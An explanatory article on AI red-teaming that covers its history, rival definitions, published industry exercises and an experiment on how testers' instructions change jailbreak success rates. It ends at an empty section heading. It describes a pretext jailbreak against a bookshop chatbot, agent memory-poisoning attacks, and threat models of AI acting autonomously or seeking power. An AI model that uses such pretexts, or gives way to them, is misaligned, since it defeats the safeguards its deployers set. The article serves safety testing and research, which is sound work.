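# AI red-teaming: what the term means, and whether it can be a general remedy for AI harms

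## From war games and computer security to AI models

AI red-teaming means probing an artificial intelligence system as an adversary would, to find out how it can fail. The testers form a red team, a group that plays the adversary of its own side or of a client to expose weaknesses before a real opponent does. AI companies test their products this way before and after release, and governments have included the practice in AI policy.

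In an invented example of such an exchange, an online bookshop has a chatbot that recommends detective novels and is instructed never to give away an ending. A tester asks who the murderer is in one novel and gets a polite refusal. She then writes that she is proofreading the back cover and needs to check the spelling of the culprit's name. The chatbot's next reply contains the name. The tester saves the exchange, notes the date and the chatbot's version, and tries the same story with ten other novels to see whether it works in general.

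The shop's instruction is a safeguard, meaning any measure against harmful behaviour. Other safeguards include refusals that a developer has trained into a model, filters that scan messages, and bans on abusive accounts. The proofreading story is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The model is the trained network that produces the text. It is one part of a system that also includes the shop's instructions, its filters, the catalogue software that the model can search, and the users and setting around it. The bookshop could fix this flaw without changing the model, for instance by adding a filter that checks each reply against a list of culprits.

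### Playing the enemy

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) cites the writer Micah Zenko in tracing the practice of appointing someone to argue the other side to the thirteenth century, when the Catholic Church created the office of Devil's Advocate to argue against candidates for sainthood. The term "red team" comes from the US military, which used it as early as the 1960s for teams that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour, with a blue team representing the United States (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*).

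In April 1964, for example, officials from the State Department, the Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency and the Joint Chiefs of Staff acted out an escalation of the war in Vietnam in one of the Pentagon's Sigma games. They concluded that American air power would do little against the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the south, who needed only 15 tons of supplies a day. In a later Sigma game, the red side at times had separate teams for China, North Vietnam, the Viet Cong and the Soviet Union, so "red" already meant the opponent in general.

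Four decades later, the term covered much more than war games. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a report by advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, applied it to stand-in adversaries, devil's advocates who criticise an organisation's own plans, and even advisory boards that offer an independent judgement. According to the board, organisations set up all three to challenge themselves. Zenko's definition is about as broad, and a review of his book from NDU Press (2017), the publishing arm of the US National Defense University, remarked on "a small problem of definitions". The vagueness that people now complain of in AI red-teaming therefore predates the term's use in AI.

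One programme in the board's report resembles the testing of AI models more closely than the war games do. In the early 1970s the US Navy set up a team to look for weaknesses that the Soviet Union might exploit to threaten American missile submarines. The team worked from physics, asking what was technically feasible, rather than trying to think like Soviet officers. Its members could see the details of the submarine programme and were free to criticise it. They answered to a senior official outside that programme's management who could order corrections.

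The board did not think such conditions were common. Its chairman called the Defense Department's record with red teams "mixed at best". Some teams lost their independence by guessing what the sponsor wanted to hear, while others were too far removed from the decisions to influence them. Teams that played a foreign adversary sometimes assumed it would think as they did. Task force members who had served on red teams recalled rarely receiving a clear statement of the objective. A company that tests its own chatbot can fail in all of these ways.

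### A security engagement, step by step

The same report already lists attacks on computer systems as one setting for a stand-in adversary, and red-teaming acquired a settled procedure in computer security. Suppose the bookshop hires a red team to find out whether an outsider could steal its customers' card numbers.

Before testing begins, the two parties agree on rules of engagement. According to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), these rules set the scope of the exercise, the limits on what the testers may do, their legal protection, and who will be told about a flaw and when. The rules also contain a threat model, a statement of who might cause harm, by what means, with what resources and to what end. The bookshop's threat model might describe a criminal gang that wants card numbers to sell and has modest funds and no accomplice on the staff. The rules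 might also put the warehouse machinery off limits and forbid the testers to copy any real card number they find.

Reconnaissance comes next. The testers collect what the gang could learn from outside, such as employees' names on social media or job advertisements that reveal which software the shop runs. They also scan the shop's network for machines that respond to outside connections. Then they analyse the vulnerabilities, working out which of their findings are real weaknesses and which of those this gang would be likely to use. Suppose they have found an outdated server and a helpdesk clerk who resets passwords over the telephone.

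Exploitation is the break-in. A tester phones the clerk, pretends to be a colleague who has locked himself out, and gets a new password that opens one computer. The testers search that computer for more passwords and move from machine to machine until they reach the payment database or the shop's defenders (the blue team) notice and shut the testers out.

The testers then write a report in which they demonstrate the weakness and argue how serious it is. The bookshop is responsible for fixing it, though Sinha and colleagues stress that the two sides should work out the fix together. If the weakness is in software that other firms also use, the testers or the bookshop must also warn the software's maker.

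A penetration test is an authorised attempt to find and exploit weaknesses in a computer system within an agreed scope. It can involve the same tools as red-teaming, and the boundary between the two is not sharp. Sinha and colleagues, for example, draw on a penetration-testing standard for their account of the rules of engagement. The main difference is that penetration testers start with a piece of equipment and look for holes in it, usually with the defenders' knowledge, while a red team starts with an adversary who wants something and takes whatever route that adversary would take. This can include phone calls and physical entry, and the defenders often get no warning. Feffer and colleagues quote a description of red-teaming as mapping vulnerabilities "from a threat lens", which means much the same thing.

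An audit differs more from red-teaming. Auditors check a system or an organisation against stated criteria and reach a finding on each one. A red team that gets in through the helpdesk may never have tried the outdated server, in which case the bookshop won't learn from its report whether that server is secure. Feffer and colleagues also cite a warning from Wood and Duggan, two earlier writers on security red teams, that red-teaming "is not an audit" and that treating it as one can reduce how much people share about possible vulnerabilities. This makes sense, because employees who expect a grade have a reason to keep quiet about the server, even though the red team would learn more if they talked.

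### The move to AI

By 2017 researchers in adversarial machine learning had written many papers on inputs that make a model fail, such as a picture altered so that an image classifier mislabels it. But systematic attacks on AI systems in actual use had barely begun. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) proposed adopting red teaming from computer security. Their report grew out of a February 2017 workshop in Oxford and had 26 authors from universities, AI laboratories, a security company, and civil-liberties and policy groups. They listed red teaming first among the security practices for AI developers to study and adopt. They wanted developers to use it extensively, especially in critical systems, to find safety problems as well as security holes.

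They considered two areas especially suitable: contests in which attackers and defenders both use AI tools, and attacks on machine-learning models themselves. In an appendix, they acknowledged that they did not know whether red teams could detect most serious vulnerabilities or whether the "surface area for attack" was too broad. They also asked who should be responsible for the exercises, what would motivate them, and how organisations could share the lessons without handing methods to attackers.

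The scope of that report matters for judging the claims others later made for red-teaming. Brundage and colleagues dealt only with cases in which someone uses AI, or compromises an AI system, to undermine someone else's security. They set aside mass unemployment and races between competing developers that erode safety, though they called such threats "real, important, and urgent". They left algorithmic bias to an existing literature on unintended harm. They expected AI red-teaming to be useful more broadly, but their argument for it concerned deliberate attacks.

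The phrase "AI red team" is several years older than the current wave of generative AI, according to *How to Improve AI Red Teaming*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Its meaning changed with language models. In 2022 DeepMind used language models to attack a language model, and Anthropic hired several hundred crowdworkers to make a chatbot "behave badly". After OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, red-teaming went from a specialist exercise to a normal step in bringing a product to market. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) describes the term as having "taken on a life of its own". By January 2025, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) had drawn lessons from tests of more than 100 generative AI products at Microsoft alone.

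The purpose of red-teaming shifted as it moved to AI models. Conventional security work mainly concerns harm to an organisation, and the gang in the bookshop example wants something that the shop is guarding. Testers of a generative model more often try to provoke a hateful, false or dangerous reply, which may hurt the reader or a third party. Gillespie and colleagues observe that ordinary users may provoke such replies by accident, so the red team ends up as a kind of adversary to the product's "intended or presumed use". Sinha and colleagues describe a further case, in which an AI system might act on its own in ways its developers never intended. The software itself is the adversary in that threat model, and the nearest parallel they find in computer security is the disloyal insider.

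### Which stages the literature covers

AI red-teaming seems to have taken its name from computer security without much of the procedure. A review at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute covered 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cybersecurity red teams. Sinha and colleagues, most of whom had worked on that review, sorted the papers by the stages of an engagement they mention. All of the AI papers describe an attack on an AI component, but none reports a preparatory stage in which the parties agree on rules, scanning, vulnerability analysis, or the exploitation of ordinary software. The cybersecurity papers cover these stages far better, but none reports an attack on an AI component.

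In the bookshop, the AI team would go straight to the chatbot and start telling it stories, while the security team would inspect the whole building except the chatbot.

The figure of zero out of 99 reflects only what researchers wrote down. A paper that presents a new jailbreak technique is not an account of a commissioned engagement, and the researchers may have had no client with whom to agree on rules. Companies may also do more than they publish, a limitation that Feffer and colleagues acknowledge in their own study of six public red-teaming exercises. The count is therefore weak evidence about what happens inside AI companies, but much better evidence about what outsiders can learn from the published work. They can learn how to attack a model, but very little about how to decide whether the model is the right thing to attack.

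That decision has practical consequences. Sinha and colleagues relay the criticism that jailbreak researchers often don't state their threat model and ignore easier ways to get the forbidden content, such as a web search. The tester who coaxed the murderer's name out of the chatbot is open to the same criticism, since anyone who wants the name can buy the novel. Her finding shows that the safeguard is weak, but whether that matters depends on what else the shop lets the chatbot do. If it can also look up customers' orders, a story like the proofreader's may be an easier way in for the gang than the helpdesk, and testing the model by itself would not reveal that.

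For the same reason, the first lesson that Bullwinkel and colleagues draw from Microsoft's tests is to understand what the system can do and where people use it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) divides red-teaming into two levels, one for the model and one for the whole system over the course of its development. Typing prompts into a chat window tests only part of the second level. For example, CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* says that prompt-based testing tools are not equipped to find ways an attacker might feed the model inputs that never pass through its guardrails.

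Sinha and colleagues note that secure parts can combine into an insecure system, and that with the right controls engineers can build a secure system out of insecure parts. For example, a jailbreak of the bookshop's model would be of little use to the gang if the model had no access to customer records. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) summarises the remedies drawn from the comparison with cybersecurity: formal threat models, operational stages like those of a security engagement, and better communication between the testers and the system's owners. Sinha and colleagues go further and want AI red-teaming to become a branch of cybersecurity red-teaming, but not everyone in the field agrees.

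## Competing definitions of AI red-teaming

People who disagree about whether AI red-teaming belongs to cybersecurity often use the term for different activities. Discussions usually start with President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which defined it as a "structured testing effort" that looks for an AI system's weaknesses, usually under controlled conditions and with the developer's cooperation. The order added that dedicated red teams do most of this work with adversarial methods, and that the flaws include harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse. Feffer and colleagues found this description "strikingly vague".

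The US government has since rescinded the order, as Gillespie and colleagues note, but some of its wording is still in use. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* with only the first sentence of the order's definition, which doesn't mention red teams or adversarial methods. The US Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office defines it even more loosely, as an "evolving term" for any of a number of exercises that look for vulnerabilities or bugs.

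The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, published its own definition in the same month as the order. *What is Red Teaming?* (2023) defines the term as a "structured process for probing AI systems and products" for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure.

OWASP, a software security non-profit, has a longer list of aims. According to its *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), testers combine human expertise with automated tools to find gaps in users' safety, the operator's security, the trust of users and partners, and the system's performance. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (October 2026) sets out eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping (charting the points where an attacker could reach the system), exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting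 and remediation. Most of these match the stages of the bookshop's security engagement. In the persistence phase, according to an account of the July draft by NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, testers check whether an attack outlasts a single chat, for instance by corrupting the memory of an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks through software tools).

Outside industry, *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (Friedler, Singh and colleagues, 2023), a policy brief from the research institute Data & Society, describes people interacting with a system to make it produce "undesired outcomes" and then looking for fixes. According to CSET (2025), many people think of an AI red team as a group that tries to "break" a generative model by getting unwanted outputs from it. In *AI Red Teaming*, Spring and Bawa, two officials at CISA, the US cybersecurity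 agency, define it as "third-party safety and security evaluation". The other definitions don't require a third party. Read literally, this one means a company can't red-team its own product.

### Five points of difference

Sinha and colleagues treat imitating an adversary as the defining feature of red-teaming, so testers need a specific adversary to imitate. The 2023 order was less strict, saying only that red teams "most often" use adversarial methods. Participants in a December 2024 CSET workshop generally agreed that AI red-teaming involves such methods, but CSET notes in a footnote that some testers and researchers think the term now covers safety testing in which nobody imitates an attacker.

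Some of this disagreement is about words. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* points out that "adversarial" sometimes refers to malicious behaviour, such as breaking into a system, and sometimes to stress-testing, which means running a model under extreme or unexpected conditions to see whether it stays accurate, fair and safe. A customer who writes to the bookshop's chatbot in a mixture of Welsh and English puts it under stress without meaning any harm. The report also notes that OpenAI said in its GPT-4 documentation that "stress-testing" or "boundary-testing" might be a better name for some of this work.

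The definitions also differ on whether the target is a model or a whole system. The Forum's brief says that red-teaming often covers data, infrastructure and applications as well as outputs. OWASP's guide has testers examine the model, then the filters and instructions around it, then the connected software and storage, and then how people use the product. In practice, according to CSET, most exercises concentrate on a single model. This can be deliberate. Anthropic asked biosecurity specialists to find out whether its model could help someone cause biological harm, and gave them an interface without the public version's monitoring and enforcement tools. Those tools would have interfered with testing what the model itself could do.

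Most of the definitions include both safety and security, but everyday use of the term leans towards safety. In a 2023 article, CSET described safety as reducing harm from misuse or malfunction, and security as defending systems against malicious actors. It argued that people who equate red-teaming with clever prompting tend to neglect security threats, such as hackers stealing a model or the data it can access. OWASP's guide also includes performance. If red teams are responsible for every confident mistake a chatbot makes, red-teaming becomes hard to distinguish from ordinary quality control.

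Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have all used the term red-teaming, but their exercises differed in how testers decided what to look for. The Frontier Model Forum describes two rounds at Microsoft. In the first, more than 20 specialists explored the raw GPT-4 model with no fixed list of risks, hoping to find as many kinds of failure as possible. In the second, more than 50 tested the Bing chat product in weekly sprints, working from the risks found in the first round, though they still found new ones. OpenAI recruited 41 outside researchers and professionals, began with a guess about which areas were most dangerous, and adjusted it as results came in. Anthropic's biosecurity testers started from threat models that the company had drawn up with experts, and spent more than 150 hours on them over six months. CSET says that people often confuse red-teaming with capability elicitation, which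 means testing a system to learn what it can do. Microsoft's first round was at least partly capability elicitation.

Automated red-teaming, in which an AI model writes the attacks and often judges the replies, is the hardest case to classify. In 2022, DeepMind used one language model to write questions for its Gopher chatbot and a scoring model to pick out the harmful answers. The approaches it tried produced about 500,000 questions that drew offensive replies. Friedler and colleagues speak of "people" who interact with a system, which would exclude automated attacks, but the Forum presents them as red-teaming.

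A stored list of prompts is harder to count as red-teaming. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* calls interactive prompting the most common form of red-teaming for generative AI, and explains that "interactive" often means that testers learn from the model's replies and adapt. A fixed list can't adapt, whereas DeepMind's question-writing model could, because the researchers trained some versions of it on questions that had worked. The Forum also separates red-teaming from large-scale measurement. Microsoft's testers found individual examples, which the company then used as seeds for larger test sets. On this view, a red team helps produce the fixed list, but running it is measurement.

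### Four exercises under each definition

Suppose the bookshop's chatbot goes through four exercises. At a book fair, each visitor gets 50 minutes to attempt three set tasks, such as making the chatbot give away an ending or reveal an invented card number. Then the shop's staff run a benchmark, in which one program sends the chatbot 1,000 stored prompts and another counts the bad replies. Next, outside security testers try to reach customers' orders through the chatbot and the software around it. Finally, an outside auditor sends pairs of requests that are identical except for the customer's name, and checks whether the difference in discounts stays within a preset limit.

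The table applies each definition's wording to the four exercises. Several answers are judgement calls. The table treats OWASP's manual as a method, so the answers for it show whether each exercise would go through the eight phases.

| Definition | Public contest | Prompt benchmark | Intrusion test | Bias audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order | Yes | Yes, though untypical | Yes | Yes, though untypical |
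| NIST | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Frontier Model Forum | Yes | No, this is measurement | Yes | Unclear |
| Friedler and colleagues | Yes | No, no people interact | Yes | Doubtful |
| CSET | Yes | No | Yes | Only if adversarial |
| Spring and Bawa | Yes | No, the shop's staff run it | Yes | Probably not |
| OWASP, 2025 guide | As one part | As one part | Yes | As one part |
| OWASP, 2026 manual | No | No | Yes | No |
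| Sinha and colleagues | No, no realistic adversary | No | Yes | No |

The definitions differ most on the bias audit. It qualifies under the 2023 order, which named discriminatory outputs as a flaw to look for and did not require adversarial methods. It probably does not qualify under Spring and Bawa's definition, because they cite NIST's meaning of safety, which concerns danger to human life, health, property or the environment, and an unfair discount is unlikely to count. The audit also fits awkwardly with Friedler and colleagues' wording, because the auditor measures how the chatbot treats customers without trying to provoke it into discriminating.

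Spring and Bawa's condition also has the odd result that the benchmark could count as red-teaming if the shop paid another company to run the same program with the same prompts. Microsoft's work on Bing would largely not count, because the company did it mostly with its own employees.

The intrusion test is the only exercise that every definition in the table counts as red-teaming. Among the papers that Sinha and colleagues sorted, it is also the exercise that AI red teams describe least, so as far as outsiders can see, the field rarely does it.

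### What six exercises and 104 papers had in common

Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University examined what people had done under the name of red-teaming. They picked six exercises from reports and news stories: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on Gopher, two by Anthropic on successive versions of its Claude model, and the 2023 public contest at the hacker conference DEF CON. They also collected 104 research papers. For both sets, they asked how the testers understood red-teaming, what they tested and for which risks, who they were, what resources they had, and what resulted. They compared their conclusions with the comments NIST received when it asked the public for advice on red-teaming.

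They found that the exercises differed in four main ways. The first was purpose: Anthropic's testing of Claude 2 looked for national-security risks, whereas more of the exercises looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. The second was what they tested, which could be a finished product or a model without its safeguards. The third was the setting. Two of the exercises ran for six or seven months before release, while crowdworkers and contest visitors spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. The fourth was how the results were used. The organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour in three of the six cases, and none of the six exercises led a company to withhold its model.

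The testers found harmful behaviour in every case, including problems that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Feffer and colleagues therefore think red-teaming is worth doing, but they object that an outsider can learn very little from the term about what took place.

The papers varied just as much in method. In 20 of them, people wrote or collected the attacks by hand. Another 42 added AI models, typically to generate test cases or spot errors, and 14 used a search procedure that keeps altering a prompt until it causes a failure. The remaining 28 targeted a specific part of a model or its surroundings, such as a step in its training. More than half of the papers used AI or a search algorithm to find failures, so a definition that requires people to do the probing would exclude many of them. The researchers also assumed very different attackers, from a person who can only type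 prompts to someone who can tamper with the training data.

Feffer and colleagues also sorted the papers by type of risk. They called a risk "dissentive" if people may disagree about what it is and how much it matters, as with hate speech. They called a risk "consentive" if they thought nobody would accept it in any context, as with leaking private information. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with dissentive risks, 19 only with consentive ones, 14 with both and two with neither. That balance is strange for a practice that took its name from computer security, where everyone would agree that a stolen password is a problem.

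Some of the variety comes from how they searched. They searched for both "jailbreak" and "red-teaming" because they considered the techniques similar in spirit, but a researcher who publishes a jailbreak may never have claimed to be red-teaming. Their case material is also thin in places, since four of the six exercises appear in the Frontier Model Forum's brief, in which the companies describe their own work. The comments to NIST are better evidence that the field lacks a shared definition. Companies, academics and civil-society groups all asked for a clearer one, and even firms experienced in red-teaming wanted concrete guidance.

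Feffer and colleagues drew up a question bank for anyone who plans or reports an exercise, instead of offering another definition. Before testing starts, the organisers should state which version of the model they will test, what safeguards it already has, which threat model they are using, what would count as success, and whom they chose as testers and why. They should also record the time, computing power, access and tools that the testers get, and whether these resemble a real adversary's. Afterwards they should say who may read the report, what the exercise cost, who is responsible for the fixes and how anyone will check that the fixes work.

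In answering the question bank, the organisers of the book fair contest could easily name the model and the tasks, but they would struggle to name an adversary who has 50 minutes and three set goals. A reader could then see what the contest was good for without first deciding whether to call it red-teaming. However, the question bank sets no standard for passing, so an organiser can answer every question honestly and still have run a poor test. Feffer and colleagues leave developing rubrics for judging protocols to later work.

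### Is it a branch of cybersecurity?

The best argument for treating AI red-teaming as part of cybersecurity is that attackers use whichever route is easiest, whether or not it involves the AI. A gang that wants the bookshop's card numbers will get them through the chatbot, the outdated server or the helpdesk clerk. Sinha and colleagues conclude that a team confined to the AI, or to everything except the AI, can't imitate that gang properly.

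They also argue that extending cybersecurity's existing rules of engagement, threat modelling methods, shared tools and procedures for disclosing flaws should be faster and cheaper than inventing replacements. The field has already adapted to big changes such as the spread of the internet and the move to cloud computing. To show what AI lacks, they describe a case in which researchers discovered a way to extract training data from language models and told OpenAI, which fixed the problem. Google later released models with the same weakness. Sinha and colleagues think better coordination might have prevented this.

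Spring and Bawa reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They treat AI red-teaming as part of AI testing, and AI testing as part of software testing, and then answer three claims that AI is special. The first claim is that AI brings new dangers to people, and they reply with the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose faulty software led to several deaths in the 1980s. The second is that AI needs unusual reliability checks, and they reply that engineers already test braking software against slippery roads and unexpected pedestrians. The third is that AI behaves randomly, and they reply that ordinary programs can too. The Therac-25's flaw, for example, was a race condition, in which operations run in the wrong order, and such errors appear unpredictably.

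They overstate this last point when they call software "fundamentally probabilistic". In support they cite Rice's theorem, a computer science result that no general method can settle non-trivial questions about the behaviour of every possible program. The theorem holds even for programs with no randomness, so it shows that software can be impossible to predict in general, not that it is probabilistic.

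People on the other side think AI differs in kind from software. They want separate centres for reporting AI flaws and separate reward schemes for those who find them, and they worry that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly. Perhaps their best argument is that an AI red team often can't tell clearly when it has succeeded. According to OWASP's guide, a conventional team knows it has succeeded when it steals an administrator's password, but a chatbot may answer the same question well one day and badly the next. The testers have to decide how many bad replies amount to a flaw, and whether the attack or ordinary variation caused them. They may also disagree about whether a reply was bad, as with what Feffer and colleagues call dissentive risks.

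Flaws in AI models are also harder to repair than flaws in ordinary software. A programmer can often close a security hole with a small change to the code, but many of the best-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix, as Sinha and colleagues concede. After more than a decade of work, researchers have made little progress on image classifiers that fail on subtly altered pictures. The cause of a particular failure is also hard to find, because nobody can read a trained network the way a programmer reads source code. The usual routine of reporting a flaw, patching it and announcing the patch does not suit such cases very well.

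Sinha and colleagues make a good case that AI developers could manage flaws that nobody can fully remove, as cybersecurity engineers have done for years. Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors, is one example. Engineers patch the specific attacks they know about and add other protections around the weak part, so that an attack takes more effort.

Their answer to what counts as a failure is weaker. They advise security teams to consult psychologists or sociologists when an exercise covers harm to people, which amounts to admitting that the teams can't judge such harm alone. There may also be no attacker to imitate. If a teenager asks the bookshop's chatbot for diet books and gets dangerous advice, she isn't attacking anything, and a team that imitates criminals could easily miss the problem. The case for joining cybersecurity is convincing when someone wants to break in or steal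 something, but much less so when the product harms an ordinary user.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues that both cybersecurity and AI have reduced red-teaming to a contest to break things, when its original purpose was to challenge an organisation's assumptions. The process it proposes starts before a model exists, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all, and continues through design, data, development, deployment and maintenance until the system is retired. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* also favours the wider tradition, which includes arguing for an alternative view and simulating a failure as well as probing for weaknesses. One cybersecurity practitioner interviewed for the paper said a red-teamer's job was to tell people they needed a risk assessment, and "not to attack models".

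Their definition has precedent, since the Defense Science Board counted devil's advocates as red teams in 2003. But if questioning a business plan is red-teaming, the term covers much of what any careful manager does. Compliance with a rule requiring red-teaming in this broad sense would be even harder to check than compliance with one based on NIST's single-sentence definition.

### What depends on the choice

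Some companies already have to red-team as a condition of doing business. OWASP's guide quotes a requirement, connected with Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment, that start-ups conduct red-teaming exercises on security, copyright, content abuse and other potential harms. The quoted sentence does not specify a method.

Suppose the bookshop buys its chatbot from a supplier whose contract promises a "red-teamed" product. Under NIST's definition, the supplier could keep that promise by running 1,000 stored prompts overnight. Spring and Bawa's definition would require it to bring in outsiders. Under Sinha and colleagues' definition, the testers would need the bookshop's permission to attack its order system and perhaps its helpdesk. These tests would differ widely in cost and in the flaws they could find. CSET warned regulators in 2023 that a testing requirement without a common definition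 would be "wide open for interpretation".

The definition also affects who gets the work. OWASP's guide notes that experts on bias and toxicity may be on a different team from security experts, and it recommends that everyone involved agree on scope and objectives at the start. If a company budgets for red-teaming and its security department defines the term, the bias audit may need separate funding. A broad definition avoids that problem but lets the company spend the whole budget on whichever test is cheapest.

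People can also misread the results. Anthropic's biosecurity exercise examined a model's knowledge, while the contest at the book fair tests whether safeguards hold. A customer who hears only that a red team found no serious problems could assume that the model lacks dangerous knowledge, when strong safeguards are blocking access to it and a new jailbreak could expose it. CSET suggests that exercises meant to test safeguards should perhaps always include a version of the model without safeguards for comparison.

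## How the choice of harms and instructions shapes the findings

Before testing begins, organisers decide whether to leave the safeguards on, which adversary to imitate, which harms to look for and what to tell the testers. Each of these decisions makes some findings likely and others almost impossible. The question bank that Feffer and colleagues drew up in 2024 includes most of them.

### Decisions before the first prompt

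OpenAI gives outside testers access at different stages, and what they can learn depends on the stage, as Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*. Testers who get an early model without safeguards can learn something about its abilities, but not how safe the product will be. Once the developer has trained the model to refuse some requests, testers can try to get round the refusals. A later version may have filters too, but perhaps not the monitoring and account bans that will protect the released product. Testers can examine the model and all its safeguards together only after release, when the public is already using the product.

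Timing also affects how long a finding stays true. If the bookshop's testers get the chatbot to reveal ten endings in March and the shop adds its filter for culprits' names in April, the March results no longer describe the product.

Sinha and colleagues want the threat model to be as specific as possible. They advise testers to build profiles of likely attackers from intelligence about real attacks and from the system's own records, and to update them often. But a specific threat model also excludes many risks. A team that imitates a gang trying to steal card numbers won't find out what a bored employee could do by editing the chatbot's instructions. Ahmad and colleagues start from a wider question, "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?", which can include harm that nobody intends.

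At OpenAI, employees usually choose the first areas to test, because they know what the developers expect of the model. Outside experts may then narrow or widen the list. For GPT-4, the company prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and signs that the model might act autonomously or seek power. For DALL-E 3, which makes images, it focused more on misinformation and how the pictures represented different groups of people.

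OpenAI varies its instructions to testers according to its goal. It lets them explore freely when it wants to discover new risks, and gives them fixed areas, threat models and reporting formats when it wants structured results. The interface also matters. Ahmad and colleagues expect testers to explore more in a ChatGPT-style window than in a data-labelling tool that leads them through specific tasks.

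### An experiment on wording

Some of the researchers behind the question bank have since tested how much the instructions matter. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) first reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated. The instructions varied along 13 dimensions. Some concern the text, such as its length, how narrowly it names the risk, and whether it defines harm or gives examples. Others concern the exercise, such as the testers' expertise, time limits and pay. The instructions ranged from a single line to more than 500 words. Instructions for people often list forbidden actions, while those for AI attackers commonly tell the model that no ethical or legal rules apply to it.

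The experiment used five sets of instructions for human testers, written by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. An AI model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies and minds), at three levels of precision for each harm, which produced 45 sets in total. For physical harm, the broadest version named only physical harm, the middle one named loss of life, and the most precise added the example of instructions for making the poison ricin.

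The rewritten instructions kept the style of Anthropic's original but changed the target. The original told testers to make a chatbot behave badly and suggested asking it for help robbing a bank. One version about autonomy told them to make the chatbot take control of the user's decisions and suggested claiming to be too stressed to decide anything.

An attacking model then wrote 100 prompts from each set, and the researchers used them against five models whose weights anyone can download, for a total of 22,500 attacks. An automated procedure revised each prompt to make it more effective. Another AI model rated each answer from 1 to 10, and a rating of 6 or more counted as a success. Some responses failed for technical reasons, which left 20,812 to analyse. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

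| Instructions | Autonomy | Physical | Psychological | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm named broadly | 0.192 | 0.146 | 0.207 | 0.183 |
| Harm named at middle level | 0.189 | 0.131 | 0.160 | 0.161 |
| Harm named precisely | 0.153 | 0.125 | 0.227 | 0.173 |
| With examples | 0.253 | 0.184 | 0.207 | 0.217 |
| Without examples | 0.129 | 0.104 | 0.191 | 0.144 |
| With definitions of harm | 0.158 | 0.138 | 0.155 | 0.151 |
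| Without definitions | 0.192 | 0.133 | 0.226 | 0.187 |
| Short | 0.169 | 0.109 | 0.243 | 0.180 |
| Medium length | 0.159 | 0.133 | 0.151 | 0.149 |
| Long | 0.199 | 0.157 | 0.232 | 0.192 |

Instructions with examples produced about 50% more successes than those without (0.217 against 0.144). Instructions with definitions had fewer successes than those without (0.151 against 0.187), except for physical harm. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to copy, while a formal definition may trigger a refusal.

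As the instructions became more precise, the overall success rate of attacks fell from 0.183 to 0.161, then rose to 0.173. Only psychological harm followed this pattern, while success rates for the other two harms fell at each step. The drop was sharpest for physical-harm attacks on GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models. These succeeded 13.9% of the time with the broad instructions and only about 5% with either of the narrower ones, apparently because the model's safeguards were good at recognising explicitly lethal requests. An organiser who asked only about ricin would think the model much safer than would an organiser who asked about physical harm in general.

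However, making an instruction more precise also changed its subject. Under autonomy, the two narrower levels were about copyright, and the most precise gave the example of reproducing a long passage from a novel. A lower success rate there may reflect how models treat copyright rather than how they respond to precision.

On the researchers' figures, an organiser who picks a different harm changes the result almost as much as one who picks a different target model. A typical change of harm shifted the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by a factor of about 1.24, and a typical change of model by about 1.31. For an attack that starts with a 17% chance of success, the first would raise it to about 20% and the second to about 21%.

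That near-tie probably depends on which models they compared. In an appendix, they added a sixth target, a proprietary frontier model with much stronger defences. This widened the spread among models, and the factor of 1.31 rose to about 5.7. The four properties of the instructions still had effects in the same directions, but the choice of model evidently matters far more when some models are hard to attack.

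The experiment is also limited because one AI model did nearly all the attacking, using instructions meant for people. Human testers might skim a long text or ignore a poor definition, and the researchers say that simulations can't replace studies with people. A single AI judge scored every answer, so any bias in its scoring affects all the rates.

The researchers deliberately varied the harm and how precisely it was stated, but they only observed the effects of length, examples and definitions. Two of the five originals contained examples and two contained definitions, but the originals also differed in many other ways. Meta's, for instance, defined offensive language but also told testers to avoid swear words and keep messages under 30 words. When the researchers repeated the work with a frontier model as the attacker and allowed for other differences among the originals, the evidence for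 examples became borderline and the evidence for definitions disappeared. Both effects returned when they stopped allowing for those differences.

Together, the four properties explained only about 6% of the variation in whether an attack succeeded. Adding the harm, the original text and the target model raised that to about 10%. Wording therefore seems to have a modest effect on how often attacks succeed. This matters most when comparing two success rates, because a gap of a few percentage points could come from the instructions alone.

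### Where the list of harms comes from

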